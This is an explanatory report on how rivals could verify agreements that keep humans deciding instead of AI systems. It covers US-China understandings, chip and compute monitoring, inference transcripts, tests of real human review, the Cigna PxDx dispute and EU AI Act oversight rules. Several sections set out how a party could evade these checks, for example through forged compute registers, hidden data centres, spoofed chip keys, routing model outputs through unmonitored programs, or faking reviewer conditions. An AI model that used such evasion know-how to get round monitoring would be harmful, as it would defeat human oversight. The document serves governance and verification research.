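# Verifying compliance with agreements that restrict delegation of authority to AI

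## What these agreements restrict and what it means to verify them

An agreement restricting delegation of authority to AI commits rivals, whether firms, armed forces or governments, to leave certain decisions to humans. Delegation of authority means letting an AI system's output settle a decision, whether or not a human formally signs it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of possible AI treaties by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The definition also applies to companies with little change.

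A person often still formally approves decisions that have been delegated to AI. At a software firm, for example, an AI system might propose changes to a large program and an engineer might accept them. Manheim and Homewood (2025) observe in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that tests can check such changes, but that monitoring them in real time is of little use because even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will do. If the engineer accepts whatever passes the tests, the AI system has made the decision.

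In an army, software may pick out objects in drone footage and rate them as threats before an officer approves a strike. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on military AI, distinguishes recognising a target from deciding to destroy it. An officer who has twenty seconds per target and no other source of information has in practice delegated both to the software. The same can happen in a government agency. In a benefits office, for example, a model might score claims for likely fraud, and a caseworker might suspend payment on every claim above a threshold without opening the file.

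### Why rivals might want limits and expect cheating

Delegation is attractive mostly because it is faster and cheaper. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He also warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans, and he expects AI to make repeated mistakes that kill people. Two armies could both prefer a slower contest with fewer such mistakes, but each could still want to be the only one that speeds up.

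Harack and colleagues compare this position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each gains more by defecting. Suppose the outcomes have the following invented values, with A's payoff first.

| | B keeps humans deciding | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans deciding | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains one point by delegating whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore delegate and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. If B would detect A's cheating with probability *p* and respond by delegating too, A's expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. This is less than the 3 points for compliance when *p* exceeds one third. Other payoffs would move the threshold, but better detection would still make compliance more attractive relative to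 cheating.

Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War with making more kinds of arms control realistic and eventually enabling the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

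The model does not fit every decision. When careless delegation mainly hurts the party that delegates, as when a bank's software approves bad loans, restraint is already in that party's interest, and a rival's promise of restraint adds little incentive. Verification matters most when the delegating party gains speed and others bear much of the risk.

AI developers face a version of this problem among themselves. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, concerned deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems take over the work of building further AI systems. A firm could delegate many decisions in that work, such as which experiment to run or which change to accept. A firm that held back alone would risk falling behind its competitors, and it would have reason to doubt a competitor's unverified promise to hold back too. Baker and colleagues cite cases in which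 leading AI companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

The most prominent recent attempts to set such limits are understandings between the United States and China. In 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

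After a second summit, in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet next by November and that the governments would open a channel for AI incidents. It remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel and said that it respected the American wording.

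Human control became a more explicit part of the programme in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

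The status of this understanding is uncertain. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reproduces a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz found that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems. One government has thus described a military rule, while the other has described a general aim, and a verifier cannot test compliance until the parties agree on one text.

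Even Bessent's version does not define its central term. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether the commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has published rules or a means of checking them. Udinmwen (2026) also noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

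The incident channel would not fill this gap. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, according to Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks the likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The channel would rely on the side that suffered or caused an accident to report it, and would not reveal a commander who approved every machine recommendation without reading it.

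The Shenzhen understanding, as far as the public record goes, restricts delegation without providing for mutual verification. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, but it relies on regulators to supervise firms rather than on rivals to inspect each other. A ban on autonomous weapons remains a proposal. The available methods also could not yet support an agreement with working mutual checks. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on computations in data centres to go from unverifiable to verifiable over the same period. Their pessimism about weapons concerns the detailed behaviour of mobile devices, so it applies less directly to decisions people make at desks in a headquarters, a bank or a ministry.

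### Real human control and nominal review

Bessent's phrase, that humans should be "involved", covers both real human control and nominal review. Real control exists when a named human has the information, time, competence and power to decide otherwise, and uses them. In nominal review, a human approves AI outputs without judging them. Both leave a signature, so a signature alone doesn't show which one took place.

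Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include humans "to check a box" but were not built to respect their judgment. They call the result a "veneer of human oversight" over what is essentially an automated process. The usual term for a person placed inside an automated process, "human in the loop", covers both good and bad designs. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can exercise effective control, but they ask for intentional design and a substantive argument that the particular system achieves it. This suggests that, under an agreement, the party running the system should have to make that argument.

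They also distinguish control from oversight. Control is applied before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or happens after the event, and it often works through detection, repair and incentives. An official who reviews last month's automated decisions is exercising oversight, but however good the review is, the AI system still made the decisions. A rule that a human must *make* each decision therefore requires control.

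Speed and lack of understanding both limit what the human can contribute. Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene before the harm occurs. When the reviewer lacks understanding, a second signature from an equally uninformed officer adds little. According to Manheim and Homewood, further review can reduce the errors of a fallible reviewer, but it cannot help with failures that the reviewers don't understand well enough to find.

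The parties also have to agree on where a decision begins and ends. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector. Management can describe it as an automated process with outside oversight or as one system that includes a human, though the machinery is the same either way. A party to an agreement can choose between descriptions in the same way. If software narrows 5,000 possible targets to 12 and an officer chooses carefully among the 12, the officer controls the last step. The parties have to specify in the treaty whether discarding the other 4,988 was also a decision.

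### Two rivals with 10,000 decisions a month

For example, two rivals, A and B, might agree that a named human with the power to refuse must make every decision of a certain kind. The rivals could be armies approving strikes or banks closing accounts. Each rival makes 10,000 of these decisions a month.

Compliance takes staff time. If a person spends ten minutes on each decision, 10,000 decisions take about 1,670 hours, or a month of full-time work for ten or eleven people. At thirty seconds each, they take 83 hours, which one person can manage in about two weeks. A party that slides from real control into nominal review saves most of that labour and makes decisions faster, and its records may look the same as before.

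The party showing that it complies is called the prover, and the party checking is called the verifier. A and B each play both roles. Some checking, such as by satellite or espionage, is unilateral and needs no help from the prover. The rest is cooperative and depends on the prover offering evidence. A refusal can count against the prover. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, and that nuclear inspectors already have grounds to presume that a party refusing to cooperate is hiding a more serious violation.

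Baker and colleagues, who study how to monitor large-scale computing, also distinguish declared from undeclared activity. Declared activity is what the prover reports, and the verifier checks that the report is accurate and that the activity follows the rules. Undeclared activity is everything the prover leaves out, at known or hidden sites. If we apply this distinction to decisions, B has four questions to answer about A.

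- Are all of A's covered decisions on record?
- Did a human approve each one?
- Did that human exercise judgment?
- How much cheating would matter?

Whether the records are complete is the hardest question to answer from A's own files. A decision record stores what the system showed for one decision, who decided, when, and what followed. Suppose A made 12,000 decisions but hands over only 10,000 records, all flawless. B can check every record and find nothing wrong, because authentic records don't show whether A made other decisions. Solving this completeness problem takes evidence from outside the records, such as a count of the strikes or account closures that actually occurred.

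It is easier to verify that an officer approved a decision than that the officer exercised judgment, because approval leaves a signature, a login and a time, while judgment leaves far fewer traces. An officer who agrees with the AI system 9,990 times in 10,000 may be inattentive, or the system may be very good, and the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a technical rule leaves open whether the rule addresses the policy concern behind it. For example, a requirement that each record stay open on screen for five minutes would be simple to verify, but compliance would not show that the officer had considered the record.

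How much cheating matters depends on which decisions A delegates as well as how many. One per cent is 100 decisions a month. If they were scattered among routine cases, they might not change the balance between the rivals, but 100 in the opening hour of a war could be decisive. Adequate verification, the standard most relevant here, means detecting significant violations in time to respond.

### Evidence that exposes secrets

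The obvious way to answer B is to let its inspectors read A's records, but evidence that proves compliance may also expose secrets. An army's records reveal its targets, its sources and the pace at which it can act, and a bank's reveal its customers and methods. Harack and colleagues call this transparency-security trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Triolo sees a milder form of it even in the US-China incident channel, whose durability he expects to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

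Cryptography and special hardware can ease the trade-off. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code computed from a record. The code changes if the record changes, but it doesn't reveal what the record contains. (Short or predictable records need some random text mixed in, or an outsider could guess the contents and test the guess.) Each evening A could send B the hashes of that day's 330 or so decision records. If B later gains access to a record, it can recompute the hash, and a mismatch shows that the record has changed since A sent the original hash. The hash cannot show that the record was truthful when A wrote it.

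An attestation is a signed, checkable statement that an event or computation took place. For example, a secure terminal might attest that a particular officer's key approved a particular decision at 14:02. B then has to trust the terminal, and still does not know who held the key or whether that person read anything before approving.

A could go further and use a zero-knowledge proof, which would show B mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else. For example, A could prove, without disclosing any name or target, that every record in the month's set carries a valid signature from an officer on an approved list, and that no officer signed more than 40 records in a day.

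Confidential computing suits checks that are too complicated for such a proof. The parties run agreed code on protected hardware so that neither the data nor the code leaks. A supplies its records, B supplies an audit program, and the hardware releases only the agreed result. Harack and colleagues propose running such computations in a data centre that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues report that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips, but they also list unsolved technical problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. If A's ally made the chip, B has to consider whether the protection works against A.

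## What monitoring of chips and training runs can and cannot show

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements focuses on computer chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and so does running it for many users. Harack and colleagues consider chips easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, because inspectors can count chips, while a party can copy a dataset or an algorithm onto a small drive and hide it. Baker and colleagues conclude that accounting for chips would be less intrusive than accounting for electricity, because electricity has many other uses.

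The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar with nuclear material. It tracks declared material through each facility and adds inspections, remote surveillance and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that writers on AI often cite this as a model. For an agreement on delegation, the question is whether an accurate account of a rival's chips would also show who makes the rival's decisions.

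### Locating chips and accounting for their use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses three example goals to explain what a verifier could do: locate a rival's chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that tests of a model are authentic.

Inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave. Chips could also report their own location by sending signed replies to servers in known places. A signal travels at most about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is no more than 300 km away. However, someone who extracted the chip's private key, the secret code it signs with, could make another device answer in its place.

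Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and many small sites can train a model together, but the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests measures that could start soon: inspecting data centres by video, auditing the computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, and comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business. The proposals are meant for American export controls, but they would also test methods that an international agreement could adopt later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

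Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it has to find out what they have been used for. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its work, and the verifier checks whether the unaccounted-for chip-hours are enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain, which is equivalent to 500 chips running all month. That might be too few for a forbidden training run, but several data centres could combine their unexplained hours.

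The register might be false. A verifier can re-run random segments of the declared work on a computer it trusts and compare the results, although Baker and colleagues warn that the party being checked might be able to forge records of work it never did. The verifier can also measure the chips from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current feeding a chip matched the signature of declared work. Hidden training, honest training and computing unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score could flag undeclared work but not show what kind it was. The check worked only when its reference set included every declared workload. A separate classifier for detecting training wrongly flagged all of the declared "prefill", the stage at which a model reads its prompt.

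Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text in and out, but not the large numerical updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would hinder a secret training run, but the chips could still be used to answer questions, including questions about whom to strike or whose account to close.

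Testing a model requires confidential computing hardware, which would also have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. They also note that the science of testing models is too immature to establish many important properties. For delegation, such testing could at most show which model a rival consults and how that model performs.

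### The six layers and their unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues say a verifier must check four claims: the prover's declarations are accurate, the declared work follows the rules, known data centres do no other large-scale work, and no large data centres are hidden. A careful cheat would target the claim that is easiest to fake. If a verifier had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the regime would have only a 30 per cent chance of catching it.

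To guard against this, they propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four claims, so it could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three layers are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight. The layers can support each other, since tampering with chips or sensors requires staff who might reveal it.

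Security features inside chips would give the most direct view of what the chips run. Secure boot, one such feature, allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could then sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model or output. But the verifier has to trust the same chip that does the work, and such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. They also report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected computing technologies in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

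Network taps avoid some of this trouble because both sides can inspect the taps and install them on existing equipment. The taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and the verifier would compare it with the declared work. No one yet has a complete method for using this traffic to confirm that a group of chips did only what its owner declared. Tapping all the traffic would also require manufacturers to redesign connecting hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, which is to fingerprint the data passing between a data centre and the outside world. This produces raw evidence for checking declarations but does not address undeclared chips elsewhere.

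Physical sensors are simpler still, but they give less precise evidence. Engineers would need to work out how much power a declared job should use, build enclosures that no one can secretly open, and develop tests that catch forged records. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

Baker and colleagues designed the framework for activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, a scale they chose because it covers the most advanced models and their mass use without intruding on small clusters or home computers. It will not cover them indefinitely, because chips and algorithms are improving and the same capability takes fewer chips each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build all six layers, but that cheaters could probably evade the technical ones until research progresses.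 Spending on that research was small when they wrote in 2025. They list $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and a further $2–10 million announced for related work in 2025.

### How soon rules on computing could become verifiable

The 2025 ratings by Harack and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, cover rules on weapons and data centres as well as other agreements.

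| Example agreement | If implemented immediately | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Verifiable, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | Not verifiable | Possibly verifiable |
| Regulate computations in data centres | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
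| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The improvement for data centres depends on hardware that commits each party to a record of its computations, and on a neutral data centre that checks the records without exposing them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the necessary network devices within months, but that new features inside chips would take several years. They assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and military use of AI, so their estimate isn't a best case. It does depend on governments making the effort, and after a year of inaction the improvement would still be an estimated five years away.

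Monitoring also depends on finding the chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, proposes a system for rival states that would verify computing with equipment added to existing data centres. A reader objected that governments could build data centres unknown to the verifier. The author agreed and called the problem very important, but left it outside the proposal, saying that the solutions seemed more political than technological.

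Compliance is harder to verify for weapons because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. The owner could also change the software after an inspection. Rules on how armies use weapons are especially hard to verify, since the verifier would need to know the circumstances of an attack as well as what is inside the weapon.

In the table, "verifiable" describes rules that can be stated in terms of computations, such as rules about which model ran or how much computing it used. A rule requiring a human to make a decision also concerns what happens after the computation ends.

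### Why deployment is harder to govern than development

Developing a model usually takes a large project, which verifiers can examine. Deployment, the use of the finished model, can happen anywhere the model runs. Harack and colleagues give four reasons why deployment is generally harder to govern than development.

- People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes. A security researcher and a criminal could ask the same question about a software flaw and receive the same answer, but only the criminal would be misusing the model.
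- Checking how people use a model is likely to expose more private or secret information than checking how a developer trained it.
- Even a small amount of use can be dangerous, for example if it helps someone make a biological weapon, so the verifier may need to examine a large share of all use.
- Most methods for proving which model produced an output are many times slower than producing the output.

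All four apply to delegation, but the importance of context is the most damaging. Faster proofs and better protection for secrets could eventually ease the technical problems, but they would not add information that the computing record never contained, such as whether an officer read the file.

Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to monitor all use of a model, because the verifier would have to know about every copy. Their most promising answer is to secure the model so that it cannot leave one data centre, and then monitor that data centre closely. This would be more practical for a developer's newest model than for one whose contents are already public.

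### Why delegation leaves so little trace

Suppose two banks use the same model, which reads a customer's file and recommends closing the account for suspected fraud. At one bank, an officer opens the file, telephones the customer and decides what to do. At the other, a short program reads the recommendation and closes the account. The model, the prompt, the output and the chip's electricity use could be identical in both cases. Whether the output is advice or the decision depends on how each bank has organised its work.

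Delegating decisions to AI also takes very little computing. If a model processes 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of rival A's 10,000 monthly decisions, it processes 200 million tokens a month. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, a single chip could handle a month's decisions in about 56 hours.

The 360,000 chip-hours a month that remained unexplained at the data centre are more than 6,000 times what A's whole decision process would use. Even if every decision took 100 times as many tokens, eight chips could do the work. By contrast, a project at the lower end of what Baker and colleagues set out to monitor, such as 2,000 chips running for two months, would use about 2.9 million chip-hours.

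Compliance can require as much computing as cheating, so more precise measurement would not solve the problem. If A's officers consult the model on every case and then decide for themselves, A still uses 200 million tokens. A verifier that measured every chip perfectly would get the same reading for real human control and for complete delegation. A ban on any use of AI in these decisions would at least make the computing itself a violation, but it would also prohibit advice that might help the officers decide well.

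A could also run a smaller model on ordinary office machines. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring at this scale would mean more intrusion into less powerful computers, even consumer ones. They think chip features and network taps might be able to track small-scale use of an advanced model if every copy stayed encrypted and only monitored chips could unlock it. Sensors would probably miss such use because it would fall within their margins of error. These measures would not stop A from using a model that anyone can download.

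### What records of inference could add

Some methods would give the verifier more information about individual decisions. Harack and colleagues describe an inference plan, in which a party declares how it will run a model. The plan can specify the model, hardware, amount of computing, permitted topics and limits for different users. An inference transcript then records each use, including at minimum the model's fingerprint, the input, the output and some accompanying data. With the plan, the transcript and enough computing power, a verifier could re-run the model and confirm that it produces the recorded output.

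Checking every transcript could be too expensive, so B might check a random sample, chosen only after A had sent B hashes of all its transcripts. If 100 of A's 10,000 transcripts violated the plan, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. If only ten did, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes sampling of this kind and says the evidence could link each run of a model to a particular time and piece of hardware.

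These records would help most when the model acts directly. An AI agent operates other software by writing commands, so a command to close an account would appear in its output. If the plan allows the model only to make recommendations, B could treat that command as a violation. But A could have the model write "close" and have an ordinary program on an ordinary computer close the account. The transcript would then look the same as one from a bank where an officer decides.

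Controls on tools could make this harder. The *System overview* includes rules that permit only approved models and "scaffolds", the software that gives a model its tasks and connects it to other programs. An approved scaffold might let the model read account files but not close accounts. Harack and colleagues discuss a physical equivalent for weapons, in which an inspector examines the design to confirm that the onboard AI has no access to the firing mechanism. They note that a remote automated system could send the firing command instead. The weapon would then have to stay in contact with that system, which could limit its range and usefulness.

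In an office, staying in contact takes almost no effort. The verifier would need to examine every program that can close an account, and A could still have a second system that it never mentioned. Harack and colleagues call this the central difficulty of verifying an institution's digital systems. Even if the verifier overcame this difficulty, tool controls would work only against fully automatic action and could not detect nominal review.

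Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing models to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. However, a decision might be delegated through a routine request for a recommendation, which would give the model no reason to refuse.

### Where monitoring chips helps most

Compute monitoring is more useful when delegation itself takes thousands of chips, as it might in automated AI research. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 research agents continuously and each produces 100 tokens a second. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, the agents would occupy 5,000 chips, not counting any used for their experiments. A workload of that size lasting several months would be large enough for the methods of Baker and colleagues.

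Without records of chip use, rivals would have little evidence of how a developer uses AI internally. Baker and colleagues note that testing a company's public products would not reveal unsafe internal uses of AI for research, and that the wider effects of those uses might take time to appear. A record of chip use could show that a developer was running far more agents than it had declared, or using them on a project it had promised to leave alone.

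An agreement could also require human approval at the points where research uses the most computing. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that stays locked until it receives a licence for a particular training plan. Rivals could make a named person's approval a condition of the licence, so no large training run could start on this hardware without that approval. Large runs would be far rarer than bank or targeting decisions, so a reviewer could spend days on each run. A verifier could then question the reviewer about the decision.

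This would leave many smaller decisions to the agents. Within an approved run or research budget, they might still choose which results to pursue and which changes to keep, and those choices could determine what the next model is like. The reviewer might also approve every plan without reading it. Monitoring would still show how much research had been automated and reveal the largest steps, which is considerably more than it can do for decisions that need only one chip to compute.

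Delegation is also easier to stop and restart around an inspection than chips are to move. Moving thousands of chips requires transport, staff and another building with enough power, but a manager can restore delegation by telling staff to stop opening files. In the following table, reversibility means how easily a party can switch between compliance and violation.

| | Chips | Large training runs | Delegation of decisions |
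|---|---|---|---|
| **Countability** | Inspectors can count physical units and follow them from the factory | Verifiers can add up chip-hours if the declarations are reliable | Actions may be countable, but computing records do not show who decided on them |
| **Size** | Thousands in a large data centre | Thousands of chips for months | About 56 chip-hours for 10,000 decisions, on the assumptions above |
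| **Secrecy** | Locations are sensitive, but less so than what the chips are doing | Models, data and code are valuable secrets | Records can expose targets, sources, customers and methods |
| **Reversibility** | Slow, because a party must move or replace equipment | A party can stop a run, but it keeps any model it has already trained | Fast, because a party can change an instruction or a software setting |

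## Testing whether human review is real

Computing records cannot show whether an officer studied a file or just clicked "approve", so a verifier has to examine reviewers' working conditions and what reviewers do when the AI system is wrong. Regulators and courts already find this difficult within single countries, even though they can compel a company to answer, which a rival country usually cannot do.

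### Five conditions of real control

A verifier can look for four conditions that judgment requires and for one trace that judgment usually leaves.

| Condition | What a verifier could examine | How a party could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each decision | When each file opened, when the decision followed, and how many decisions each reviewer made | Leave files open on the screen |
| Information independent of the AI | Whether reviewers can open the original evidence, and whether they do | Provide access that no one has time to use |
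| Competence | How well reviewers decide past cases without the AI's help | Send only the best reviewers to the test |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Performance targets, promotions and the later careers of people who refused | Put pressure on staff orally and keep the written policy clean |
| A record of refusals | Who refused, for what reason, and whether the organisation obeyed | Tell staff to refuse a fixed number of cases |

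A reviewer needs all of the first four. Suppose an AI system confuses two bank customers with the same name and recommends closing the wrong customer's account. An officer who sees only the system's summary could study it for an hour without finding the mistake. An experienced officer with the full file could also miss it if given only ten seconds.

Penalties for refusing can be indirect. If approving takes ten seconds and refusing takes ten minutes of paperwork, a manager who ranks officers by speed is punishing refusal, even without reprimanding anyone. The verifier would therefore need to see how managers measure performance as well as the rule that allows officers to refuse.

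If a reviewer lacks time, information, competence or authority, that is strong evidence against real control. Having all four shows only that the reviewer could have exercised judgment. Refusals are some evidence that the reviewer did so, though they are easy to misread.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows these conditions in practice. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, used internal records to report that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

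The denials came from a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna's list did not allow. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Reviewing those claims for ten minutes each would have taken one person about ten years.

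If this account is accurate, the doctors lacked time and independent information, so their medical competence made little difference. Cigna also gave them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

The process saved money because the review was so brief. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, often more than paying a small claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing all of these claims would have cost over $3.5 million, more than the saving. A party to an agreement on delegation could have the same incentive to keep human review brief.

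Appeals did little to expose mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test itself had revealed one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if half of all denials were wrong and every appeal against a wrong one succeeded, only about 2.5 per cent of denials would be reversed, so a low reversal rate is poor evidence of careful review.

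Cigna disputes this description and told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its public reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx used simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It added that the process automatically paid the vast majority of claims it covered, that PxDx denials made up less than 1 per cent of all the company's claims, and that patients had already received their treatment. These points are relevant to how much harm PxDx could do, but they do not show how closely doctors examined the claims it denied.

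An agreement that covers only "AI" would invite disputes over whether each fixed list, scoring formula or simple program counts. Cigna (2025), for example, repeated in its answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm". The parties could avoid many of these disputes by covering any software whose output settles a decision, whatever they call it.

Patients filed that lawsuit in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let only part of the case continue in March 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that all six named plaintiffs had alleged too few facts to support their claims for denied benefits, though the judge let them amend those claims. Their claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived because Cigna's own rules required a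 doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna's specific written promise of human review thus gave the plaintiffs something to enforce.

After three years of litigation over one company's software, with legal power to demand records and testimony, the court had still not decided by August 2026 whether the reviews were genuine. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were coordinating witness interviews with a second PxDx lawsuit in Connecticut. Rivals who wanted an answer within weeks would need to agree in advance on what evidence would count.

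### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed legal statements of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026, states that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The provider, which supplies the system, must enable the people responsible for oversight to:

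- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs.

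The two articles together cover competence and authority well. They set no minimum time per decision, although "support" could include time, and they do not expressly protect an overseer whose manager thinks they refuse too often. Article 14 also concerns whether people *can* override the system. An organisation could train its reviewers well and give them a working override button, yet have reviewers who never question an output.

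Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. If two reviewers each independently catch 60 per cent of false matches, together they would catch 84 per cent, but the benefit could almost disappear if the second reviewer usually trusts the first. An agreement that copied this rule would have to specify that neither reviewer sees the other's answer before giving their own.

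These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives businesses time to adopt technical standards, many of which are still unfinished.

| Date | What changes |
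|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, essential services, policing and justice |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI built into products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and public authorities must bring older high-risk systems intended for public authorities into compliance |

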